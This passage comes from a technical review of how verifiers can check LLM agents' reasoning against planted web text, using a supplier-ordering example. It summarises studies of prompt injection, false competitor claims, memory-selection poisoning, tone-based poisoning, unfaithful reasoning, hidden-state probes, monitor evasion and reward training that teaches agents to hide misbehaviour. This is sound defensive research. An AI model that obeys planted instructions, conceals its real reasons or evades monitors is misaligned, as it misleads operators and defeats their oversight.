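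The planted statement doesn't have to openly contradict anything else. B's page can show a certificate that the issuer has since withdrawn, so A's claim explains away the contrary evidence. A solver would then find no contradiction.

### Limiting who can supply a rule

The obvious remedy for Case 2 is to accept decision rules only from the company. A's rule about old certificates is then no longer a premise, so the conclusion that B's certificate doesn't count fails the check. The same restriction would exclude the planted criteria in Liu and colleagues' spam tests, if the verifier recognises them as rules.

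A verifier that rejected every rule written by outsiders would block many ordinary tasks. An agent that returns a faulty product has to follow the shop's returns policy, and one that submits a paper has to follow the journal's formatting rules. Installing software usually means following its developer's instructions.

It would be more practical to limit each source's authority to certain subjects. Supplier A may set a minimum order for its own parts, but may not define what the company accepts as a valid certificate. The user can also grant authority for one task, for example by telling the agent to follow the journal's guidelines. There is still a risk if an attacker can edit the document the user has chosen to trust.

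None of this helps with Case 3, where A supplies a fact. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) considers tasks such as reviewing a paper or ranking products, where an agent must read untrusted text to reach a decision. It proposes that the decision should depend only on the parts of the text that are relevant to the task. That is a reasonable goal, but it would not exclude A's false claim about whether B has a valid certificate, because that claim is highly relevant to the order.

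### Limiting who can supply a fact

A verifier can also restrict facts by asking whether the speaker is entitled to make the claim. *Standing, Not Truth* calls this entitlement "standing". A claim by speaker *s* about subject *u*, on a matter *p*, is admissible if

s = u, or s ∈ Authority(p)

where Authority(p) is the set of parties that the platform has designated to speak on that matter. A may state its own price because it is both speaker and subject. It may not state that B has lost its certificate, but the certificate's issuer may. The rule never requires anyone to work out whether A is telling the truth.

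The paper tested this on agents that had to choose between two software packages. In each of 72 pairs, one publisher's description contained a false sentence about the other package, for example that its developers had stopped maintaining it. A language model looked for claims about competitors, and the system removed the sentences it flagged. This stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had worked on two models. It changed none of the 348 choices between honest listings.

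CaMeL, which restricts actions based on where their values came from, did poorly on the same choices. Under a strict policy it refused all 348 honest tasks, because the package name could only come from a search result, not the user. Under more permissive policies it stopped no attacks, because the publisher's page was an authorised source.

Telling the agent who wrote each description was much less effective than removing the false sentence. This table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

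| Treatment | Attacks that succeeded | Honest choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name the publisher of each description | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| Also warn that nobody has checked claims about other packages | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| Keep the false sentence, with a note that it must not decide the choice | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
| Remove the false sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |
| Remove every description | 0 of 72 | 21.0% |

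When the publisher was named, the agent would repeat that the rival had made the claim and then rely on it anyway. In the three attacks that succeeded despite the note, the agent mistook it for an official warning about the honest package. A digital signature didn't help much either. It proved who had published the package, which nobody disputed. In a separate test, 69 of 72 attacks succeeded when the false description carried a valid signature, and in half the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

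Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of labels more directly in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. They built 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose its next action, and added a statement labelled as coming from either a trusted record or an untrusted external note. Changing only the label changed the agent's action in 5.4% of cases when the statement conflicted with the right action, and in 1.7% when it supported the right action. A conflicting statement lowered the models' support for the right action by 2.08 on a log-odds scale when labelled "trusted" and by 1.10 when labelled "untrusted", so the untrusted label removed only about half of the statement's influence.

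These were mostly small and medium-sized open models, and the tasks were stress tests, so the rates don't predict how often failures happen in ordinary use. But both sets of results suggest that software should use provenance labels to decide which text to remove from the premises, because models don't reliably take the labels into account themselves. Evidence on whole systems is scarce, since none of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues catalogued tests a complete chain of provenance.

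Checking standing can suppress true warnings, such as one developer's report that another's package has a security flaw, unless the platform designates people who may issue them. It also needs a reliable record of who published what and a way to match names. Two of the five flags it raised on honest software listings came from name-matching errors.

It also has clear gaps. Supplier A can still lie about itself, because it has standing to do so. Planted decision rules also get through, because a rule like A's isn't a claim about any particular supplier. The results are also narrower than the 130 out of 131 suggests. On 13 further models, the attack succeeded in 426 of 840 decisions, and 44 of those wrong choices remained after the system removed the false sentence. Some of these were probably unrelated to the attack, since 28 remained even after the system removed the whole description.

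### Asking a second source

The company can settle Case 3 by looking up B's certificate in the issuer's register. This takes an extra request and, for some registers, a subscription. The register may also be out of date. Many facts have no such source. For example, no software registry records whether a package's developers still intend to maintain it.

The second source also has to be independent of the first. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting a false claim into any given source. The chance that two independent sources both contain it is 0.25%, but if the second copies from the first, the chance is still 5%. A trade newsletter that repeats A's claim about B therefore gives the agent no new evidence.

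*Attacks by Content* (2025) describes a method that can protect a system as long as the attacker hasn't written every passage it retrieves. But the paper warns that a model may still base its answer on the planted passages, and that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together.

Independent evidence helps only if the agent uses it. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested this with 100 research tasks. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records, such as certificate entries and delivery logs, each lead to the right answer. The corrupted version adds one ordinary-looking article that names a different supplier.

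| Model | Right answers without the false document | Right answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

All the true records were still there, but the agents had to combine several of them to get the answer, whereas the false document stated a wrong answer directly. In some runs the agents stopped searching early. In others they retrieved records that refuted the false document but accepted the document anyway. General instructions to verify the answer helped, but didn't fully solve the problem.

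The agent in these tasks must choose between a simple falsehood and a complicated truth, so the drops are probably larger than they would be if a single lookup could settle the question. The two sets of records also agree because the researchers wrote them that way, which *DRNOISE* distinguishes from statistical independence. Still, the results are a strong reason to have the software consult the second source automatically instead of letting the agent decide whether to.

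Asking several models is no substitute for a second source if they all read the same text. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), three models debated answers after all of them had received a misleading sentence. The researchers started with equal numbers of right and wrong team answers, and the debate raised the error rate from 50.0% to 59.5%. Teams abandoned 23.7% of the right answers and corrected only 4.7% of the wrong ones.

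Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs*, describe a controller that chooses between three models' answers according to how well they agree, how well previously validated claims support them, and how far the conversation has drifted. They report no successful injections in 500 turns. But all three models receive the same incoming text, so their agreement is weak evidence that a new claim like A's is true.

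### Comparing observations that conflict

A verifier can check the pages against each other for conflicts. This takes little work when there are only a few pages, and in Case 3 the verifier would find that B displays a certificate while A claims the issuer has withdrawn it. But like a logic solver, the verifier can't tell from the conflict alone which page is right, because B has as much reason to display a withdrawn certificate as A has to invent a withdrawal.

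To resolve conflicts automatically, a system needs some other measure of quality. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) describes an earlier system, ReliabilityRAG, which maps the contradictions between answers drawn from separate documents and looks for a set of answers that don't contradict each other, taking search rank into account. This assumes that search rank, or a separate reliability score, gives some indication of how trustworthy a source is. An attacker who can push a page up the search results can exploit that assumption. A simple majority vote is also vulnerable, because an attacker who can publish many pages can win it.

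An attack may succeed even when the user specifies which evidence should decide the matter. In one experiment in *Standing, Not Truth*, the user told the agent to choose the package with the more recent release date in its official record. The attack still succeeded in 45 of 72 cases, down from all 72. In one reply, the agent reported both dates correctly and then chose the older package because its publisher called it the successor. An auxiliary verifier could catch this, because the user's rule and the two dates entail the opposite choice, but it would first have to exclude the publisher's claim from the premises.

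Sources also conflict when nobody has tampered with them, for instance when one page is out of date. Asking an employee to settle every conflict could take more time than the agent saves, so it makes sense to compare sources only on facts that affect a consequential action.

### Corruption that leaves every claim supported

An agent can also go wrong without relying on anything false. It might describe A and C accurately but never open B's page, and a verifier that checks only what the agent wrote could miss the omission.

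An attacker can also leave evidence out by controlling what an agent remembers. *MEMFORM* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that form lasting policies from records of past tasks. In one experiment, every record was authentic, but the attacker controlled which ones the agent kept. The results cover only questions that the agent answered well with a fair selection of the same size. DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved correctly on 28.8% of these questions with the attacker's selection and 96.2% when it could use all the records. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 47.6% and 93.7%.

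A verifier that checked the resulting policy against the records in memory might well find support for it, so it would also need access to the discarded records to detect the problem. Pan and colleagues also tried five existing defences on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. None protected much against selection, and one slightly increased the attack's success rate, from 68.9% to 69.9%. They don't estimate how often an attacker could control the selection in a real system. Doing so is probably much harder than writing a web page.

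Another method draws attention to a true but minor point. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a model correctly judged some code to be vulnerable. A note then pointed out that one operation stayed within its memory limits. This was true but unrelated to the flaw, which involved web content. The model changed its verdict to "safe" and reported 98% confidence.

Hu and colleagues tested such sentences on 18 models. With up to ten attempts per question, the attack overturned an average of 54.9% of correct answers from proprietary models and 80.0% from open ones. Using a single sentence chosen in advance gave lower but still substantial rates, such as 26.8% on medical questions and 20.5% on code for GPT-5.6-terra.

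The code results are less convincing than the medical ones. Half of the code samples were vulnerable, and many open models classified only 50% to 60% of them correctly, so some of the correct answers that the attack overturned may have been guesses.

A model that audited the successful planted sentences usually found no fault with them. In the tests on GPT-5.6-luna, 83.1% of those on medical questions and 90.9% of those on code passed a check against the source and were not identified as the added text. But the audit checked only the planted sentences, not the agent's reasoning. If the agent concludes that a whole program is safe because one operation is safe, a strict auxiliary verifier should reject that step, since the conclusion doesn't follow. A verifier that accepts steps that seem probable is more likely to accept this one.

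Stopping too early is harder to catch because the missing steps leave nothing to check. *DRNOISE* includes a simple model of this. Suppose an agent has read a false answer and needs *m* more searches to refute it. If it stops with probability *s* before each search, and always finds the truth if it continues, the chance that it gives the false answer is

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

With *s* at 20% and three searches left, that is about 49%. Allowing the agent more searches doesn't help, because it stops before using them.

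The remedy for both omission and early stopping is to require the agent to examine a list of evidence before it acts. For the supplier order, the list would contain all three pages and the certificate register, and an ordinary program could check that the agent had opened each one. The requirement adds searches to every task, even when the first page was right. Someone also has to know everything that belongs on the list, which is easy for three approved suppliers but may be impossible when an agent searches the open web for the cheapest part.

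### Reasoning-Style Poisoning

An attacker can encourage early stopping just by changing the tone of a document. Zhou and Wang (2025) published this attack in *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer*, and Shahriar and colleagues mention it in their survey. In this attack, a language model rewrites one of the five documents an agent retrieves, keeping details such as names and dates but making the text sound either very hesitant or very certain.

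One example concerns the film director Scott Derrickson, born on 16 July 1966. The hesitant version gives the same date but adds that the primary documentation is fragmentary. The confident version describes the facts as universally understood. Zhou and Wang argue that agents imitate the tone of what they read, so they keep checking after reading a hesitant document and stop after reading a confident one.

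The tests covered three agent designs. ReAct is a plain loop of reasoning and acting, Reflexion adds a stage of self-criticism, and Tree of Thoughts compares several candidate steps. GPT-4.1 received the hesitant text while answering questions that require several documents, and Qwen3-32B received the confident text while judging whether evidence supports a claim.

| Agent design | Tokens used, hesitant text | Accuracy, hesitant text | Tokens used, confident text | Accuracy, confident text |
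|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 2,100 → 4,300 | 84% → 83% | 1,800 → 1,600 | 72% → 55% |
| Reflexion | 4,500 → 13,100 | 87% → 85% | 3,200 → 2,900 | 75% → 58% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 15,200 → 32,400 | 89% → 88% | 11,500 → 10,800 | 78% → 62% |

The hesitant text mainly wasted computation, especially in Reflexion, where the document's doubts seem to have triggered more searches through the self-criticism step. The confident text did more damage, reducing accuracy by 16 to 17 percentage points. A classifier that detects planted instructions caught 99.2% of attacks that openly told the agent how to reason, but none of the rewritten documents.

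The attack may not leave the facts unchanged. "The documentation is fragmentary" is itself a factual claim, and presumably a false one, so a verifier could require evidence for it. "The matter is settled" is harder to test, and an agent that stops early may never write it down. A verifier that checks each step might reject some of the hasty conclusions for lack of evidence, but Zhou and Wang didn't test one.

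Their own defence is a monitor that looks for changes in how the agent reasons. It tracks three measures:

- how closely each search resembles the earlier ones
- how often the agent uses words of certainty, such as "definitely", compared with words of doubt, such as "maybe"
- how closely related the people, places and things in its reasoning are

An agent caught in a loop repeats similar searches while its confidence stays low. On a difficult but legitimate question, an agent's confidence should vary as it finds clues. With the threshold set to catch 95% of attacks, the monitor had a false alarm rate of 6.2%, compared with 42% for a step limit and 31.5% for a language model judge, which tended to classify the hesitation as thoroughness.

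The monitor could complement an auxiliary verifier because it measures how much the agent checks, not whether the agent's claims have support. But the reported tests focus on agents stuck in loops, so they provide little evidence about how well the monitor detects haste. Zhou and Wang also didn't test it against an attacker who tries to evade it.

The study also looks unfinished. The abstract's figure of up to 4.4 times as many reasoning steps doesn't appear in the results tables, and according to the appendix, details will follow once the experiments are final. It is reasonable to conclude that tone can affect how much an agent checks, but the exact numbers need independent confirmation.

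### Limiting what the verifier reads

Planted text can influence both the agent that first reads it and the verifier, the model that checks the evidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) describes this weakness in automated fact-checkers, and *Standing, Not Truth* reports it in its own tools. Developers can reduce the risk by restricting or structuring the verifier's input, but each restriction also removes information the verifier might need.

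| What the verifier receives | What this protects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning and actions only | No direct contact with planted text | Any comparison with the evidence |
| One claim and one source at a time | Text on A's page can't affect a check of B's page | Omissions, and conclusions that need several pages |
| Fixed fields, such as a price and an expiry date | An attacker has no room for an argument | Exceptions, context, and facts without a field |

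Zhou and Wang's monitor and AlignmentCheck both belong in the first row. The protection there is incomplete because the agent may repeat planted text in its own reasoning.

Fixed fields are probably the best option for the supplier order. A program could reduce each page to a price, a certificate number and an expiry date, reject anything in the wrong format, and leave the comparison to a solver. If a language model extracts the fields, planted text might still make it enter the wrong date, but the format would keep out an argument for ordering from A. Looking up the certificate number in the issuer's register would catch many wrong dates.

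But losing context can matter. A note on B's page might explain that the certificate covers a different part, and a date field can't record that. Many false claims also concern things that no field records. In *Standing, Not Truth*, 48 of the 72 planted sentences had no term referring to an official field.

Checking prose against a field can fail even when the right field exists. When a sentence gave a limit on a date, a check against the official record caught all 40 false claims and wrongly flagged one of 40 true ones. When the sentence gave a specific date, the check caught 25 of 40 false claims and wrongly flagged 21 of 40 true ones, because a claim that names only a month can be about two weeks off the recorded date.

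A developer can combine these restrictions, for example by using fields for prices and dates and checking the remaining claims separately, with one source at a time. Tasks such as reviewing a paper or judging a customer's complaint can't be reduced to fields, so the verifier has to read text that the attacker may have written.

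## When the stated reasoning is not what produced the action

In Case 4 of the supplier example, the agent reads all three pages correctly, concludes that it should order from B, and then orders from A. A verifier that checks only the written steps will pass them all. The reasoning is supported but not faithful, because something else produced the order.

Reasoning can also be unfaithful when it agrees with the action. Suppose the company now accepts any supplier with a valid certificate and a price of at most 5,000 euros, rather than only the cheapest. A and B both qualify. The agent writes that A has a certificate and is within the budget, and orders from A. Both statements are true and justify the order. But the agent may have picked A over B because of planted praise on A's page, which it never mentions in its reasoning.

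In case 4, the reasoning doesn't match the action, so a program can detect the problem by comparing the two. This comparison can't reveal the unstated cause in the relaxed task, because the reasoning and the action there match perfectly.

### Comparing the action with the reasoning

To catch a mismatch, a developer can treat the proposed action as one more step that needs support. A program tests whether the tool call and its arguments follow from the agent's conclusion. In Case 4 the conclusion names B but the order names A, so the order fails the check. Ordinary code can compare suppliers and amounts, but a model has to judge free text such as the body of an email.

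Real agents sometimes act against their stated reasoning. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, tested a defence that starts an agent's reasoning with a warning not to carry out tasks that come from tool outputs. In 4,260 runs with Qwen3-8B, 108 attacks succeeded despite the warning. When the researchers read these runs, they repeatedly found reasoning that drew the right distinction, followed by a tool call that ignored it.

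In one run, the user wanted a French restaurant in Paris that opens on Sundays. The agent chose one in its reasoning and ended by promising to give the details. It then sent an email to an outside address with the subject line "All messages with Travel Agency". Nothing in the reasoning called for an email, so comparing the reasoning with the action would have stopped the email.

The same comparison can't find an unstated cause, because it uses only two pieces of the model's output, and neither contains information about why the model produced it.

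How much this matters depends on how many actions the evidence allows. In the original task, the prices and certificates allow only an order from B. If the verifier admits only true premises, it will block an order from A whatever influenced the agent, because no supported argument can lead to that order. In the relaxed task, the agent could write a supported argument for either supplier, so a hidden influence can decide which one it chooses. The company can prevent this by adding a rule for choosing between qualifying suppliers, such as taking the lowest price. For tasks like shortlisting job applicants, it may not be able to write such a rule.

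### Early evidence from biased prompts

Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early evidence of unfaithful reasoning in 2023. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), biased prompts led models to write plausible reasoning that did not reflect how they reached their answers. An attacker could use the same effect to steer an agent to a chosen conclusion through reasoning that looks coherent.

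Chu also points out that people increasingly use chains of thought as audit logs, and argues that such audits are unsound if the text doesn't reflect the computation. That is right for audits meant to explain why an agent acted, but a support check only tests whether the agent's observations support what it wrote. If the agent writes that B has no certificate, the verifier can compare this with B's page without knowing why the agent wrote it.

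Later work suggests that faithfulness depends partly on the task. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, who argue that when a model can't solve a task without writing out its reasoning, the computation has to appear in the text. When they forced a wrong intermediate step into the text, the final answer changed to match it. A strong model can probably choose between three suppliers without writing anything, so its written reasoning may be less informative there than in a long calculation.

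### Changing a robot's reasoning

Trinh and colleagues tested directly whether written reasoning affects actions, using DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model receives a camera image and an instruction such as "turn on the stove", writes a short piece of reasoning, and then outputs the next ten movements. Because the reasoning is plain text, the researchers could edit it before the model chose its movements.

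Their edit replaced each object's name with the name of another, so "stove" might become "cream cheese box". They could apply it to the instruction, the reasoning or both. The table shows how often the robot completed the original task, with 600 runs in each row.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped after the model wrote it | 76.5% |
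| Objects swapped | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Replaced with reasoning from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows provide the strongest evidence that the text matters. The robot received the same wrong instruction in both, but inserting the correct reasoning raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points. The researchers planned this comparison in advance, and the robot did better on all ten tasks (p = 0.001). The fall from 97.3% to 76.5% is weaker evidence, because they measured it before writing their analysis plan and reported no significance test for it.

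Even so, the text doesn't fully control the robot. The researchers had predicted that correct reasoning would bring the success rate to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it stayed 38 points below. In the second row, swapping the objects caused some failures, yet in about three-quarters of runs the robot did the right task while its reasoning named the wrong objects. Someone reading that reasoning would have expected a different action. However, many of the substituted objects weren't in the scene, so the robot often couldn't have followed its reasoning.

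The effect was smaller in earlier measurements on three other sets of tasks, where the scene or a shared goal determined more of what the robot should do. Swapping objects in the reasoning reduced success on those tasks by 3 to 6 points. The effect also varies between models. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of another robot model, GraspVLA, in which the reasoning and the instruction described different tasks. The robot carried out the task in its reasoning 94% of the time and never carried out the task in the instruction.

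These experiments used simulated robots, and inserting text may itself have affected performance somewhat. An agent that shops or writes code may depend on its reasoning more or less than DeepThinkVLA does.

### When an agent settles on following planted text

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether tool-using agents decide to obey planted instructions as soon as they read them or only while they reason. If an agent has already decided when it starts writing its reasoning, that reasoning may be little more than a justification.

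They replayed AgentDojo runs up to the point where the agent first receives planted text. From each of these points, they let the agent finish the run, usually eight times with its reasoning mode off and four times with it on. Reruns from the same point differed only because of the model's random sampling.

Let p(s) be the probability that the agent obeys the planted instruction from starting point *s*, and let ȳ be the overall share of runs in which it obeys. The share of the variation in outcomes that is already fixed at reading time is

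V = Var(p(s)) / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

Suppose there are two starting points and the agent obeys 50% of the time overall. If it always obeys from one and never from the other, V is 1, because the starting point fully determines whether it obeys. If it obeys half the time from both, V is 0. If it obeys 90% of the time from one and 10% from the other, V is 0.16 / 0.25, or 0.64.

| Agent and tasks | V, reasoning off | V, reasoning on | Attack success, off → on |
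|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four sets | 0.91 | 0.62 | 42% → 32% |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 0.81 | 0.64 | 94% → 69% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 0.53 | 0.30 | 6% → 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking | 0.43 | 0.25 | 44% → 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, workplace chat | 0.41 | 0.66 | 83% → 98% |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and workplace chat | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13% → 12% |

Reasoning clearly moved part of Qwen3-8B's decision to a later point. SmolLM3 is an exception, since reading the text determined little of its behaviour with or without reasoning. Gemini's rise on the chat tasks is harder to interpret because it obeyed nearly every time with reasoning on, which left almost no variation to divide up. The confidence interval for the change runs from −0.43 to +0.58. Reasoning also made Nemotron and Gemini easier to attack, so it isn't a defence in itself.

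The effect of reasoning also depends on how the attacker words the instruction. Reasoning changed V by 0.25 on Qwen3-8B's banking tasks when the planted text posed as a message from the user, but by only 0.06 when it openly told the agent to ignore its previous instructions. Jia and colleagues suggest that a message that seems to come from the user gives the agent more of a conflict to weigh, though they didn't test this directly.

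They then cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning short at several points and let the agent continue four times from each cut. On banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning determined 36% of the variation in outcome that remained after the agent had finished reading. The first half determined 55%, and the first 70% determined 62%. Only the text written so far differed between these runs, so it must have influenced the outcome rather than just reporting a decision the agent had already reached.

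But text can influence an action without stating the reason for it. In one banking run, the planted instruction was to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had discussed last month's bill and whether the user's message was unclear, but not the password or the planted text. The agent changed the password in the original run and in all four continuations from that point. Six models that read the reasoning up to the halfway point rated the risk near zero.

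A verifier that runs just before the action has access to the rest of the reasoning and the proposed password change, and could compare that change with the user's request. This would help with an action the user didn't request, but not with the relaxed purchase, because A's product satisfies what the user asked for.

Rerunning the decision can expose an unstated cause. A developer could remove the praise from A's page and let the agent choose 20 more times. If it ordered from A in 18 of 20 runs with the praise and in 10 of 20 without it, the praise probably affected the choice, even if no trace mentions it. AgentSentry uses reruns in a similar way, but it removes only text meant to control the agent. Testing every passage this way would take too many runs, so a developer would need some indication of which text to remove.

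All of the attacks in these experiments planted instructions, so the tests don't show when an agent comes to believe a false claim. The experiments that cut the reasoning short also covered only 32 to 39 starting points per setting.

### What hidden states reveal

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which carry information from one layer of the network to the next. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from these states. Dong and colleagues trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained planted instructions.

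They recorded agents on AgentDojo and labelled each turn according to whether the agent had just received such text. For each turn they took the hidden state *h* from immediately before the agent began to write. The probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant, both fitted to the labelled turns. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

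Across eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes scored 0.93 to 0.98 on attacks, tasks and system prompts that weren't in the training data. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With Qwen3-8B, 256 labelled examples were enough to reach about 0.91.

To compare the hidden states with the written reasoning, Dong and colleagues took 634 turns in which a probe had correctly detected planted text in Qwen3-8B's input. GPT-5.4 then read the agent's reasoning and action for each turn:

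| What the agent wrote and did | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Its reasoning never considered the risk | 30.9% |
| It recognised the risk but took no effective defensive action | 47.0% |
| It rejected the planted task and acted safely | 22.1% |

In nearly a third of these turns, the hidden state contained information about the attack that the reasoning left out. But the comparison covers one fairly small model and only turns where the probe detected the attack, so it can't show how often reasoning mentions an attack that a probe misses. The information may also have had no effect on the action, since a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the hidden state.

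Detecting that an agent has received planted text doesn't show whether the agent will obey it. When the researchers trained a probe on Qwen3-8B to predict whether the attack would succeed, it scored lower, between 0.83 and 0.89. Jia and colleagues found that probes reading the first fifth of the reasoning predicted the outcome no better than a simple classifier that read the same text. A probe is therefore more useful as an early warning than as a record of the agent's true reasons.

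A developer could use that warning to decide when to run a check that takes more compute. If the probe raises an alarm after the agent reads A's page, the software could exclude the page's remarks from the premises, verify each later step, and rerun the decision without the suspect text. Dong and colleagues tested a simpler response, inserting their warning into the reasoning only when the probe raised an alarm. This reduced attack success from 47.2% to 2.9% with Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero with Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3-8B completed slightly more clean tasks than before and Qwen3.5-27B slightly fewer.

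To use a probe, a developer needs access to the agent's hidden states, labelled examples of clean and attacked turns, and separate data for choosing which layer to read. The best layer varied widely, from the second of 32 in one model to near the end in others. Usually only the provider can do this for a closed model. Dong and colleagues found that a probe on Qwen3-8B could also detect planted text in other models' recorded runs, so a company could pass its agent's inputs through a small open model. That would flag suspicious text but would not show why the closed model acted as it did.

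It is also unclear whether these probes would respond to reasoning corruption. Their training data contained planted tasks, and the Qwen3-8B probe's scores matched the description "a tool output contains a directive about how I should respond" better than any other candidate description, but A's false claim about B's certificate contains no directive. The Focus Score, which measures attention, responded to planted criteria, but nobody has shown that hidden-state probes can pick out a false fact. Also, none of the attacks on the probes directly optimised against them.

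### What operators of deployed agents can read

The company that runs an agent often can't read its full reasoning. Some agents act without writing any reasoning, as Qwen3-8B did in 26 of the 634 turns. Jia and colleagues also note that many web agents run on closed services that don't expose the reasoning, and the team had no reasoning text from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| What the operator receives | What a verifier can still do |
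|---|---|
| Full reasoning | Check each step and compare the conclusion with the action |
| A summary | Check the claims in the summary, which may omit the faulty step |
| No reasoning, because the provider hides it | Check the action against the evidence, or rely on a check the provider runs |
| No reasoning, because the agent wrote none | Check the action against the evidence |

An operator can ask any of these agents to write a short justification, with citations, before each consequential action. A verifier can then check whether the suppliers' pages support it, which may expose a misreading of B's page. But the agent writes the justification for a reader, and it may differ from the reasoning that the provider hides. The check therefore gives the operator very little evidence that the justification is faithful to that reasoning.

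Full access may also become less informative as models change. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledged in its September 2026 *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* that the model's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, attributes this to the chain of thought containing less incriminating information when the model misbehaves.

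OpenAI also concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but said that this finding came largely from tests that instructed the model to do so. Overall, it judged Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The decrease in monitorability means that a verifier has less chance of finding the real cause of a bad action in Astra's text. It doesn't mean that Astra misreports web pages more often, because monitorability is a different property from support.

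According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same parts of the network repeatedly. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until people can't read models' reasoning at all.

### Training an agent against the verifier

A developer with a working verifier may want to use its verdicts to train the agent. Suppose the training reward is

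R = T + λv

where T measures success at the task, *v* is the verifier's score for the written reasoning, and λ sets how much that score counts. Training makes outputs with a high R more likely.

Suppose that in the relaxed purchase, planted praise always leads the agent to order from A. On some runs it writes, "A's page says it is the best supplier, so I'll order from A," and the verifier scores this 0.2. On others it writes that A has a certificate and is within the budget, and the verifier scores this 0.95. The order and T are the same in both cases, so training favours the second text. After enough training, the agent gives respectable reasons every time, but the praise still determines what it buys. Because the agent no longer mentions the praise, the developer can't see its influence by reading the reasoning.

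Training could instead make the agent stop relying on the praise, which is what the developer wants. But the reward doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, and changing a sentence may be easier than changing the decision behind it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) examines the general danger that a model penalised for what a monitor finds in its reasoning may keep misbehaving and stop writing about it.

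Without any training, SAVeR's repairs and VeriCoT's revisions both got much more reasoning past the check, but accuracy hardly changed. That doesn't prove that the new text was unfaithful, but training would push the reasoning towards a high score in the same way, over many thousands of examples.

The risk is smaller if the verifier only blocks actions and its verdicts never enter the training data. But if the agent can rewrite its reasoning until it passes, it is still searching for text the verifier accepts, so the developer should limit the number of attempts and keep the rejected versions for review.

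To train for faithfulness, a developer needs a signal that depends on what causes the action. The evidence-removal test that Yu and colleagues applied to TRACER's training data comes close. A similar test for a purchasing agent could alter B's price on the page and check that both the reasoning and the order change. It should also add praise to A's page and check that the order stays the same. An agent that has only learned to write better justifications would fail the praise test, however well its justifications scored.
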